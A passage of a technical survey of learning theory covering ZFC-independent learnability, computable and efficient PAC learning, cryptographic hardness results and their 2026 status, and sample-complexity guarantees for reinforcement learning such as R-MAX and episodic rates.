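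With finitely many labels, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of intersections of at most ℓ + 1 of its rules is learnable from complete sets of answers. The number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ. With infinitely many labels and ℓ of at least 2, finiteness of a suitably extended DS dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient even for learning from complete sets, though another dimension characterizes learnability in that setting. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when the number of correct answers has no limit, no dimension determined by finite parts of the class can characterize learnability.

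### A learning problem that the axioms leave open

For some learning problems, the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not settle whether a learner exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found the first example in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017). They call the general problem "estimating the maximum", or EMX. The learner sees random draws from an unknown distribution P and must choose, from a given family of sets, one whose probability under P is within ε of the highest in the family. The journal version, *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), gives the example of choosing the advertisement for a website whose target group visits most often, without knowing in advance who will visit.

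The hard case is the family of all finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1. P may be any distribution on countably many numbers, so some finite set always has probability close to 1. Returning only the numbers in the sample is not enough. If P is uniform over a million numbers, 17 draws cover at most 0.0017% of the probability. The learner has to add numbers outside the sample, although the sample is its only evidence about P.

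Whether this is possible depends on a game between two cooperating players. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must return a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the possible points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Alice needs to send only the one with the highest number, and Bob returns every point up to it.

The numbers between 0 and 1 can't be listed in this way. The continuum hypothesis states that the set of these numbers has the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers, ℵ₁. If so, the axiom of choice implies that they can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Alice sends the last of her points in this ordering. Her other points are all predecessors of that point, and the players have already agreed on how to number its predecessors. She also sends the one of her other points with the highest number,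 so two points are enough. In general, k + 1 points are enough exactly when the set has size at most ℵₖ, the k-th infinite size after that of the whole numbers.

A strategy for the game gives a learner, which computes Bob's answer to every subset of at most two points in its sample and returns the union of those answers. Suppose 18 points are drawn from P and one is held out at random. Alice would send at most two of the 18. Unless the held-out point is one of those two, the learner can compute Bob's answer from the other 17, and that answer contains the held-out point. The learner's set therefore misses a new point with probability at most 2/18. By Markov's inequality, 17 examples are enough for ε = δ = 1/3, whatever P is.

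Conversely, a learner gives a strategy. Suppose m examples are enough for ε = δ = 1/3, and let P be uniform over a finite set of more than 3m/2 points. The sample covers less than two thirds of the set, so for some samples the learner's answer must include an unseen point of the set. Alice can leave out that point and repeat this until at most 3m/2 points remain.

The family is therefore learnable exactly when the size of the continuum is ℵₖ for some finite k. Gödel and Cohen's work implies that ZFC cannot settle whether the family is learnable, if ZFC is consistent. If the continuum hypothesis holds, 17 examples are enough, but in some other models of ZFC, no number of examples is.

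This also means that no dimension of finite character, such as the VC dimension, can characterize EMX learnability. A dimension has finite character if finitely many points and rules are enough to show that it is at least d. For the VC dimension, d shattered points and 2ᵈ rules are enough. Ben-David and colleagues compare two models of set theory that contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets of them. Any dimension of finite character has the same value in both models, but the family is learnable in only one.

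### A class of VC dimension two

In November 2026, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* found the same phenomenon in a problem closer to ordinary classification. The learner sees only messages that the correct rule flags but is judged on its mistakes across all messages. It must return a rule from the class and may not use randomness.

The messages consist of an infinite set A and a list of markers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Each rule flags either a single message or all of A plus one marker. The VC dimension is 2. Once the learner has seen two different flagged messages from A, it knows that the correct rule flags all of A, but not which marker the rule flags. Whichever rule it returns may wrongly flag a marker that makes up much of the mail.

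A learner that can use randomness picks one of many markers at random, so the risk from any one marker is small. A deterministic learner has to get this variation from the sample. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can assign each message in A its own real number, count how many sample points fall below a suitable value, and use that count to choose the marker. The count varies from sample to sample, so no marker comes up often.

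If A is extremely large, a theorem of Erdős and Rado implies that, for any deterministic learner and sample size, A has an infinite subset from which every sample of distinct messages leads the learner to the same choice. The learner then fails on some distribution over finitely many of those messages and the chosen marker. For A of size ℵ_ω, the smallest infinity above every ℵₖ, the first argument works in some models of ZFC and the second in others.

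### Replies to the independence results

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, objects that nobody could run the EMX learner, because it relies on an ordering of the real numbers that only the axiom of choice provides. With the usual structure on the real numbers, Alice's and Bob's strategies are also not measurable, so the standard theorem that compression implies learning wouldn't apply. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this by allowing only distributions on countably many points. Taylor suggests restricting inputs to numbers whose digits a program can compute. There are only countably many of these, so Alice needs to send only one point. If inputs are 64-bit numbers, there are finitely many, and Bob can return all of them without a message from Alice.

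The size of the domain also matters for the positive-only problem. On every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, including every countable one, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a deterministic learner exists. ZFC proves that these conditions can fail to determine this on some domains, but the domains in that proof are larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking power sets finitely many times.

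None of these results affects the fundamental theorem for ordinary binary PAC learning, where ERM is a proper, deterministic learner for every class of finite VC dimension that meets the measurability condition. The theorem still links VC dimension to learnability for Caro's class, described earlier, even though a given system of axioms can't determine that class's VC dimension.

### Learners that have to be programs

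PAC theory usually defines a learner as any function from samples to rules, whether or not a program can compute it. In 2020, Agarwal and others proposed requiring the learner to be a program, with no limit on its running time. Under this requirement, finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class is learnable.

*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) discusses one of their examples, in which all computer programs and all messages are numbered. Rule i flags message 2i, and it also flags message 2i + 1 if program i eventually stops on its own number as input. The VC dimension is 1, and each rule is easy to compute by itself, since it flags at most two messages. But a proper learner that is a program would solve the halting problem. Given enough copies of message 2i with the label "bad", it has to return rule i, the only rule that flags that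 message. Running rule i on message 2i + 1 would then show whether program i stops. An improper learner avoids this by using the larger class of all rules that flag at most two messages.

Sterkenburg proved that a program can properly learn a class, with a sample size that a program can also calculate, exactly when the VC dimension is finite and some program carries out ERM. ERM is necessary because a program can use the learner to carry it out. If D chooses uniformly among the n examples of any given sample, excess risk under D is a multiple of 1/n, so a learner with ε below 1/n must sometimes return a rule with the fewest possible errors. A program can find such a rule by running the learner on every possible sample of the required size from D and keeping the best result. Sterkenburg also proved a conjecture by Agarwal and others that some class of finite VC dimension cannot be learned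 by any program, even improperly, although a program can recognize which rules belong to it. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) studies computable learners for more than two labels.

Requiring the learner to be a program removes the dependence on the size of the continuum, but ZFC still leaves some cases unsettled. Sterkenburg shows that no program can decide, for every class in a suitable computable family, whether a program can learn it. If ZFC settled every case correctly, a program could decide them all by searching through proofs. So if everything ZFC proves about arithmetic is true, there are infinitely many classes for which ZFC does not settle whether a program can learn them.

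## Whether a learner can run in reasonable time

Even a learner that is a program may take too long to run. The sample sizes in the earlier sections determine whether a sample contains enough information to pick out a good rule. The results there mostly assume that ERM can be carried out, and the obvious way to do that is to try every rule in H. For conjunctions, that means about 3.5 billion rules with 20 yes-or-no features and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ with 100.

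Conjunctions have a shortcut. The learner starts with all 2k conditions on k features, each feature once as required and once as forbidden. It deletes every condition that a bad message in the sample violates. It never deletes a condition of the correct rule, so its final conjunction is at least as strict as that rule and passes every good message. With 20 features and the 2,497 examples calculated earlier, this takes at most 100,000 checks.

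Efficient PAC learning adds a time limit to the definition. It considers a family of classes, one for each number of features k, and requires a single algorithm to meet the PAC guarantee for all of them in time polynomial in k, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the correct rule. The rule it returns must also run in polynomial time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this requirement, a learner could leave all the computation to the rule by returning the raw sample with an instruction to search H for a fitting rule whenever a message arrives.

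### A class that is hard only in its own format

Suppose a filter has three lists of conditions and flags a message that meets every condition on at least one list. This rule is a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. With k features, there are at most 3³ᵏ such rules, so for 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives a sample size of 6,892.

Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn such rules, even with only two lists, unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. RP contains those that can be decided in polynomial time by a randomized algorithm that has some chance of missing a solution but never reports one when none exists. Most researchers believe that RP is smaller than NP.

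The proof for three lists starts from three-colouring, the NP-hard problem described earlier in which linked nodes need different colours. Each node corresponds to one possible feature of a message. The proof constructs a bad message for each node, with every feature except that node's, and a good message for each link, with every feature except those of the two linked nodes.

If a valid colouring exists, so does a filter that fits these messages. Its red list requires the feature of every node that isn't red, and the other two lists work the same way for their colours. The bad message for a red node lacks only that node's feature, which the red list doesn't require, so the filter flags it. The good message for a link lacks the features of two nodes with different colours. Every list requires at least one of those features, so the filter doesn't flag the message.

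Conversely, any filter that fits the messages gives a colouring, in which each node takes the colour of a list that its bad message meets. Linked nodes get different colours. If their bad messages met the same list, that list couldn't include a condition on either node's feature, because each feature is present in one of the messages and absent from the other. The good message for the link would then meet the list too, and the filter would wrongly flag it.

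To use a learner for colouring, let D be uniform over these messages and set ε below one divided by their number. A proper learner must then return a filter that makes no mistakes, if one exists. A fast proper learner would therefore colour networks quickly, and every other problem in NP reduces to colouring.

### The same class in another format

The difficulty disappears if the learner may return a different kind of formula. "(A and B) or C" means the same as "(A or C) and (B or C)". In the same way, a message meets every condition on at least one of three lists exactly when it meets at least one condition in every triple made by taking one condition from each list. Every 3-term DNF formula is therefore also a 3-CNF formula (conjunctive normal form), a long conjunction of clauses of the form "a or b or c".

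The learner can treat each possible clause as a new feature and run the deletion algorithm for conjunctions. With 20 features, there are 1,140 ways to choose three and eight ways to choose which of the three to negate, which gives 9,120 clauses. (Shorter clauses aren't needed, because requiring "a or b" is the same as requiring both "a or b or c" and "a or b or not c".) The run takes fewer than six billion checks, which a computer can do quickly, whereas there are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to write three lists.

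The disadvantage of the larger class is that its guarantee requires more examples. The class has up to 2⁹¹²⁰ rules, so the finite-class formula gives about 632,000 examples, 92 times as many as before. In general, the sufficient sample size grows as k³/ε instead of k/ε.

Blanc and colleagues recall Pitt and Valiant's proof that halfspaces whose weights must all be 0 or 1 are also hard to learn properly. They are easy to learn if the learner may output any halfspace, so a hardness result for proper learners is weak evidence that a class is hard to learn in general. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, regarded a class as unresolved until someone finds a fast learner or proves that the class is hard to learn in every output format.

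### Hardness for every output format

Cryptography provides such proofs. A pseudorandom function belongs to a family indexed by secret keys. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can tell it from a function whose values are independent coin flips.

Suppose an efficient learner existed for such a family. We could train it on examples from an unknown function and test the learned rule on new inputs. The rule would be right about 99% of the time if the function came from the family, and about half the time if it was truly random. We could therefore use the learner to distinguish the family's functions from random ones, which no fast algorithm is supposed to be able to do. The form of the learned rule doesn't matter, because we only need to run it.

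With 128-bit keys there are at most 2¹²⁸ functions, so 9,172 examples contain enough information to learn one at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. But finding a key that fits them by brute force means trying about 3 × 10³⁸ keys.

Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to much simpler classes by using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. Attackers can make labelled examples on their own by encrypting random bits, using each ciphertext as an input and the original bit as its label. The correct rule for labelling the inputs is decryption, so a learner that predicted the labels even slightly better than guessing would break the encryption.

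This shows that simple rules are hard to learn only if decryption is simple. The RSA encryption system decrypts by raising the ciphertext to a secret power. Kearns and Valiant include the repeated squares of the ciphertext in the input, which reveals nothing secret because anyone can compute them. Decryption then only requires multiplying some of these squares together, which a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner exists for such formulas.

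These proofs need a stronger assumption than RP ≠ NP, which requires only that some instances of a problem be hard. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes the stronger kind of assumption as average-case, meaning that randomly chosen instances, such as those with random keys, must be hard too. Nobody has replaced it with RP ≠ NP, and a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao helps explain why. They showed that if a standard type of reduction proved a class unlearnable in every format from RP ≠ NP alone, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of problem classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect.

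### Halfspaces when none is perfect

If some halfspace labels every message correctly, linear programming finds suitable weights quickly. In the agnostic setting, the known hardness results depend on three different assumptions.

NP-hardness is enough to show that proper learning is intractable. In 2006 Guruswami and Raghavendra, and separately Feldman and others, proved that even if some halfspace labels 99% of a sample correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that labels 51% correctly. The result still holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50.

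An improper learner might still succeed, and ruling that out takes an average-case assumption. Daniely (2016) used random constraint problems, in which each constraint fixes whether the number of 1s among a few chosen variables is odd or even. With many random constraints, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumed that no fast algorithm can distinguish such a collection from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. The proof turns the constraints into labelled examples, so that some halfspace is almost perfect when the constraints are nearly satisfiable, and the labels are random when the constraints are random. A fast learner that did noticeably better than guessing could therefore distinguish the two cases, contradicting the assumption.

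In 2022 Tiegel reached a similar conclusion by assuming that no fast algorithm can always approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The link to learning is a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which the task is to recover secret numbers from linear equations that hold only approximately. The equations look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret numbers.

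All three results allow the wrong labels to occur wherever they make learning hardest. If each label is instead flipped independently with the same probability, efficient learners for halfspaces exist.

### Statistical queries and parity

Another kind of lower bound needs no unproved assumption but covers only some algorithms. In 1993 Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it queries the average of some function of the message and its label, and receives a value within a tolerance τ of the true average. Many common methods fit this model, including gradient descent when each step averages over many fresh examples.

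All such methods fail on parity functions. A parity rule has a secret set of features and flags a message if an odd number of them are present. With k features there are 2ᵏ such rules. Under the uniform distribution, any two of them disagree on exactly half of messages, so a rule that closely matches one does little better than guessing at predicting another.

Queries reveal little about which parity is the secret rule. If labels are written as +1 and −1, any query with values between −1 and 1 is the sum of a part that does not depend on the label and a part b(x)·y. The answer therefore depends on the secret rule only through its correlation with b. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with b add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ in size. For all the others, the oracle may answer as if the correlation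 were zero.

Each query thus eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With 100 features and τ = 0.001, a learner would need about 10²⁴ queries.

Yet parities are easy to learn from ordinary examples. Each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, whose unknowns indicate which features are in the secret set, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. A statistical query bound therefore limits one family of methods, not all learners. However, a single wrong label can spoil the solution that elimination finds. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Some cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of learning parities with noise.

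### Buying speed with extra examples

The 3-CNF learner ran fast but used more examples than it would have needed with unlimited computing time. Blumer and colleagues suggested in 1989 that such tradeoffs might be general. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron later proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that any fast learner for some classes must use extra examples. Blanc and colleagues were the first to prove such a tradeoff from NP-hardness.

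The class uses SAT, the problem of finding values for v yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. Each rule belongs to one formula φ and takes as input the name of a formula and a position i. If the input names φ, the rule outputs digit i of the error-correcting encoding of φ's first solution. If the input names any other formula, or if φ has no solution, the rule outputs 0.

The VC dimension is 1. A slow learner needs only on the order of 1/ε examples, because a single example labelled 1 reveals φ and the learner can then search all 2ᵛ assignments for the solution. A fast learner skips the search but has to see most of the digits, which takes on the order of v/ε examples.

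To show that nothing fast works with far fewer, Blanc and colleagues turn a learner that uses m examples into an algorithm for SAT:

1. Given φ, pick m random positions. Nobody knows the correct digits there, so try all 2ᵐ possibilities.
2. Run the learner on each labelled sample and read off its rule's output at every position.
3. Decode each set of outputs. When the guessed digits are the correct ones, the learner's rule is probably right almost everywhere, and the code repairs the remaining errors.
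4. Check whether any decoded assignment makes φ true.

With m = 20, this takes about a million runs of the learner. If m grows only as log v, the number of runs is polynomial in v, so a polynomial-time learner would imply RP = NP. With m = v, the procedure is no faster than trying every assignment. It has to be this slow because a fast learner exists at around that sample size. Restricting m to logarithmic growth also lets the proof avoid the barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao.

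It follows that RP = NP if and only if every class in a broad family, which includes almost all commonly studied classes, has a polynomial-time learner that uses on the order of d examples.

### What the 2026 results change

Several of these assumptions came under pressure in the last months of 2026.

| Hardness result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper learning of 3-term DNF; proper agnostic halfspaces | RP ≠ NP | Unproved but intact |
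| Fast learning of the SAT class with order log v examples | RP ≠ NP | Unproved but intact |
| Fast learning of the SAT class with δv examples, for a small constant δ | Randomized ETH | Assumption false |
| Agnostic halfspaces, any format | Random constraint problems are hard | No known refutation |
| Agnostic halfspaces, any format | Generic lattice problems are hard | Intact, with new support |
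| Boolean formulas, any format | RSA is secure | Uncertain |
| Parities by statistical queries | None | Proved |

Blanc and colleagues assumed the randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to prove the sharper version of the tradeoff, that any learner with at most δv examples needs exponential time. The October algorithm refutes that assumption by solving 3SAT in time that Aaronson (2026) gives as roughly exp(v/√(log v)). For a million variables, this divides the exponent by only about 4, ignoring constants. The running time is still far from polynomial, so the algorithm does not affect results that need only RP ≠ NP. Much of the sharper version also holds under a randomized form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the proposed replacement for ETH described earlier. The same four steps then show that a fast learner would need more than v^0.99 examples.

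A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared in October. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, lists a talk on it by Dana Moshkovitz. The conjecture is that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard, so results that assumed it now follow from NP-hardness alone. In 2011, for example, Diakonikolas and others used the conjecture to show that proper agnostic learning is hard for filters that compare a fixed-degree polynomial with a threshold, much as it is for halfspaces.

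Hardness results based on lattices need more care because on November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm has an advantage only when the structure is far larger than in deployed systems. That reassures cryptographers, but hardness results in learning theory describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an attack that works only at enormous sizes still matters to them. A hardness result for learning based on these structured lattices could no longer imply that learning takes exponential time on a quantum computer, but it could still rule out polynomial time, since the attack takes slightly more than that.

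Tiegel's theorem uses generic lattices, which lack that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems of this kind, and that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of these systems.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Until the companies give details, outsiders cannot tell whether the assumption behind the RSA-based result for Boolean formulas still holds. That result already applied only to learners on ordinary computers, because a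 large quantum computer could break RSA.

Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2006 that if generic lattice problems are hard, then intersections of many halfspaces are hard to learn, whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. Boolean formulas of polynomial size can express these intersections, so under the same assumption the formulas would remain hard to learn even if RSA were broken.

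## Guarantees for reinforcement learning

In most of the settings so far, the learner has no influence on which examples it receives. A mail filter in daily use has some, because if it blocks a message, nobody reads the message and the engineers never find out whether it was harmless. A program that answers support requests has more, because each reply affects what the customer writes next.

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) explains why sample complexity is harder to study in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. The data depend on the learner's own actions, so they are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. The learner sees the immediate reward of an action, but not which action would have been best in the long run. Training and use are also not sharply separated, so the learner often loses reward while trying things out.

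The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, such as the stages of a support case, and A actions, such as the possible replies. An action earns a reward, here between 0 and 1, and leads to a random next state whose distribution depends only on the current state and the action. A policy chooses an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward from a given state, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Episodic problems instead restart after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, and usually have no discount. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible.

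### Three guarantees with one name

Researchers use the term PAC for at least three kinds of guarantee, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

| How the learner gets data | What the guarantee promises | Behaviour during learning |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that accepts queries about any state and action | The returned policy is ε-optimal | The learner takes no real actions |
| Real episodes | The returned policy is ε-optimal | No limit on losses |
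| One unbroken run | The learner follows a policy that is not ε-optimal on at most m time steps | Limits the number of bad steps |

Kakade's sample complexity of exploration counts the bad steps a learner takes, but those steps need not come first. A support program could behave well for a year, then meet an unfamiliar kind of case and start experimenting. A guarantee on the number of bad steps also doesn't limit how much harm each one does.

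Another weakness is that the definition compares the learner with the best policy from its current state. If the program deletes a customer's account and nothing can restore it, every policy may have value 0 from then on, so the learner counts as optimal forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) accept this limitation in *R-max* because a learner without prior knowledge can't know that an action is disastrous before trying it. They consider their results interesting mainly where every state remains reachable from every other.

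### R-MAX step by step

Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-MAX, explores by assuming that anything unfamiliar is as good as possible. They describe it for games against an adversary. For an MDP it works as follows:

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown. In the learner's model, an unknown pair earns the maximum reward of 1 and leads to a fictitious state where every action earns 1 forever.
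2. Compute the best policy for the next T steps in this model. Follow it for T steps or until another pair becomes known.
3. After each action, add one to the visit count of that pair and record the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair reaches m visits, mark it as known. Replace its fictitious entries with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of next states, then plan again.

Assume first that the model is exactly right about known pairs. Elsewhere it only replaces real rewards with higher ones, so the reward it predicts for its best policy is at least the optimal policy's real reward. The model and reality differ only on runs that reach an unknown pair. If the policy reaches one within T steps with probability q, its real average reward is at most q below the prediction, and so at most q below the optimum. The learner's policy is therefore either within 0.01 of the optimum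 or has at least a 1% chance of visiting an unknown pair, though the algorithm doesn't determine which.

Discovery must end because the agent can make at most SA·m visits to unknown pairs before all SA pairs are known. With 1,000 pairs, the expected number of T-step phases with a shortfall above 0.01 is at most 100,000·m. For discounted rewards, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar argument. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a policy that is not ε-optimal has at least a 0.5% chance of reaching something unknown within about 530 steps.

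The observed frequencies are estimates, so m must be large enough to make them accurate. If every transition probability is within ε/(ST) of its true value, the average reward of any policy over T steps changes by at most ε. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted a polynomial bound rather than a practical one, and for S = T = 100 and ε = 0.01, their formula gives m = 6.4 × 10¹⁹.

Kakade's analysis of a modified R-MAX reduced the bound on the number of bad steps to order S²A, with the other quantities fixed and logarithms ignored. Describing all the transitions also takes about S²A numbers. His lower bound grows only as SA, which suggested that a learner can act well without an accurate model. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. The upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states.

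### Why random exploration can fail

A learner could also explore by choosing actions at random. Suppose a support case needs 30 correct replies in a row, each chosen from two options. A wrong reply sends the case back to the beginning, and only the 30th correct reply in a row earns a reward. A learner choosing at random takes an average of 2³¹ − 2 steps, more than two billion, to earn its first reward.

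R-MAX needs at most 1,800 steps on this problem. The problem is deterministic, so one visit to a state-action pair is enough to learn its reward and next state. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that R-MAX then needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the horizon, which here gives 30 × 2 × 30.

Random exploration works well if mistakes are easy to undo. If a wrong reply sends the case back by only one stage, the average falls to 930 steps. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) describes this difference using the covering length, the number of steps needed to try every state-action pair at least once with probability one half. If random actions have a polynomial covering length, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can use them to find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

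### The rate with a simulator

With a simulator, the learner can query every state-action pair n times, build a model from the observed frequencies and compute the best policy for that model. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that this simple method needs a total of order

SA·ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it fixes the number of queries for each pair in advance. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had derived the same rate for estimating the values of actions. They also stated a matching lower bound, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in the proof published in 2013.

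For S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the maximum value, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) is 1,000 × 1,000,000, or 10⁹ samples. The logarithmic factor raises this to about 10¹⁰ for δ = 0.05. With the constants in Zurek and Chen's theorems, 17 trillion samples are enough and about 112,000 are necessary, a wide range even though the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate.

The third power of the effective horizon comes from small differences that add up over time. Suppose an action earns 1 per step and the rewards continue after each step with probability 0.99. Its value is 50.3. A second action, whose rewards continue with probability 0.9904, has a value of 51.3, so choosing the first action loses the whole ε. Telling the two apart is another biased-coin problem and takes roughly 64,000 tries.

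Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives the fourth power in the upper bound, which means 100 times as many samples here. This allows for an error proportional to 100/√n at each step and adds up the errors over 100 steps. But the variance of the total reward is the sum of the individual steps' contributions and can't exceed 100², so the steps can't all be as unpredictable as Hoeffding's inequality allows.

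Zurek and Chen's own contribution is to reduce the logarithm. The estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated transitions, which is the problem of a rule chosen after the data. Earlier proofs set the value of one state by hand, so that the other values no longer depended on that state's samples, and took a union bound over a grid of possible settings. The grid had to become finer as ε shrank or the horizon grew, which added to the logarithm. Zurek and Chen noticed that the error increases with the value set by hand, so it is enough to check two settings, one on each side of the actual value.

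### Episodic rates

A learner that works through real episodes can't choose which state to examine next, but it can still achieve the best possible order of sample complexity. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that order SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for every ε, ignoring logarithms, and that even a simulator wouldn't improve this. With S = 100, A = 10, H = 100 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10⁹ episodes of 100 steps each, or 10¹¹ samples. This is 100 times as many as in the discounted example, because the transition probabilities may differ at each of the 100 steps.

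Earlier algorithms achieved the same rate only for very large samples. UCBVI, from 2017, needed at least S³AH³ episodes, which is 10¹³ in the example, before its bound became optimal.

These results start from regret, the total by which the learner's policies fall short of the optimum over K episodes. Regret counts the size of each loss, so a bound on it constrains behaviour during learning. The best possible order is √(SAH³K). The square root in Zhang and colleagues' bound also contains the fifth power of a logarithm, which is about 54 million for K = 10⁹.

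In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed this factor from the main term. Like R-MAX, their learner is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, but its optimism takes the form of a bonus, added to the estimated values, that shrinks with each visit. Earlier bonuses included a logarithm of K to keep all the estimates above the true values with high probability. In the new bonuses, the logarithm also shrinks as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true values, and the proof bounds the total loss from these errors.

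The result is asymptotic in practice too, because the bound's second term, of order H³S²A·(ln K)², is the larger one in the example until K reaches about 4 × 10¹⁹, ignoring constants. Zamir and colleagues also derive a PAC guarantee by picking a random policy from those the learner has played, repeating the procedure to raise the confidence, and keeping the best of the resulting policies. This guarantee matches the lower bound of order H³SA·ln(1/δ)/ε² only when ε is small, below about 0.00006 in the example.

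### Too many states to visit

All these rates grow with S, so they are useless if nearly every support case is new. With labelled examples, the sample size depended on the class of rules rather than the number of possible inputs, but in reinforcement learning a good class is not enough to remove the dependence on S.

In a variant of the 30-reply problem, the program is not told whether each reply was right. Every sequence of replies leads to its own state, and exactly one of the 2³⁰ sequences earns a reward. The class contains one policy for each sequence, so one of its policies is perfect. Since ln N is only 20.8, the finite-class formula would give about 2,400 examples for a class of filters this size at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Here, any learner needs more than 500 million episodes on average to find the correct sequence if it is chosen at random. Engineers can test every filter on a single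 labelled message, because they can compute what each would have answered, but an episode tests only the policies that would have made the same choices.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning within a policy class can require on the order of C·ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, even with a simulator. C is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can reach at any single step of a deterministic problem. For the 30-reply class, it is 2³⁰. Kakade describes methods by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that need no more samples when there are more states, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the horizon.

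Learning becomes possible again if experience with some policies carries over to others. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys several such conditions, including a low Bellman rank. A candidate value function's Bellman error in a state is the difference between the value it predicts there and the reward plus the value it predicts for the next state. The Bellman rank is the rank of a table for one time step, with a row for each policy used to reach that step, a column for each candidate function, and the average Bellman error in each cell. If the rank is 10, a candidate with zero average error in ten suitably chosen rows has zero average error in every row, so ten policies can supply all the data. With S states the rank is at most S, because each row depends only on how often the policy reaches each state. In the 30-reply problem the rank is in the hundreds of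 millions.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long a learner can keep meeting inputs whose values it can't predict from earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but clearly disagree on that one. For linear functions of k features, it is of order k, up to a logarithmic factor. The class of functions that are 1 on a single sequence of replies and 0 on all others has VC dimension 1, but its eluder dimension is over a billion, because any untried sequence may still be the one with value 1. The Bellman–eluder dimension applies the same idea to Bellman errors.

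A low Bellman rank or eluder dimension is sufficient for learning but not necessary. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to obtain a condition that is both. Given a current estimate M̂ of the environment and a number λ, the learner chooses a distribution p over policies to make the following quantity small in the worst environment M:

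average over p of [ loss of the policy in M − λ·(squared distance between what the policy would reveal in M and in M̂) ]

If the coefficient is small, the learner can always act so that, in any environment where it loses much, it also gets evidence of its mistake. This is impossible in the 30-reply problem because, however the learner spreads its choices, there is some sequence it tries with a probability of at most one in a billion. If that sequence is the right one, the learner loses nearly everything and almost never sees evidence of its mistake.

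The 2021 upper and lower bounds differed in several respects. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) closed all but one of these gaps with a modified coefficient. Neither version of the coefficient bounds computing time.

### Training language models

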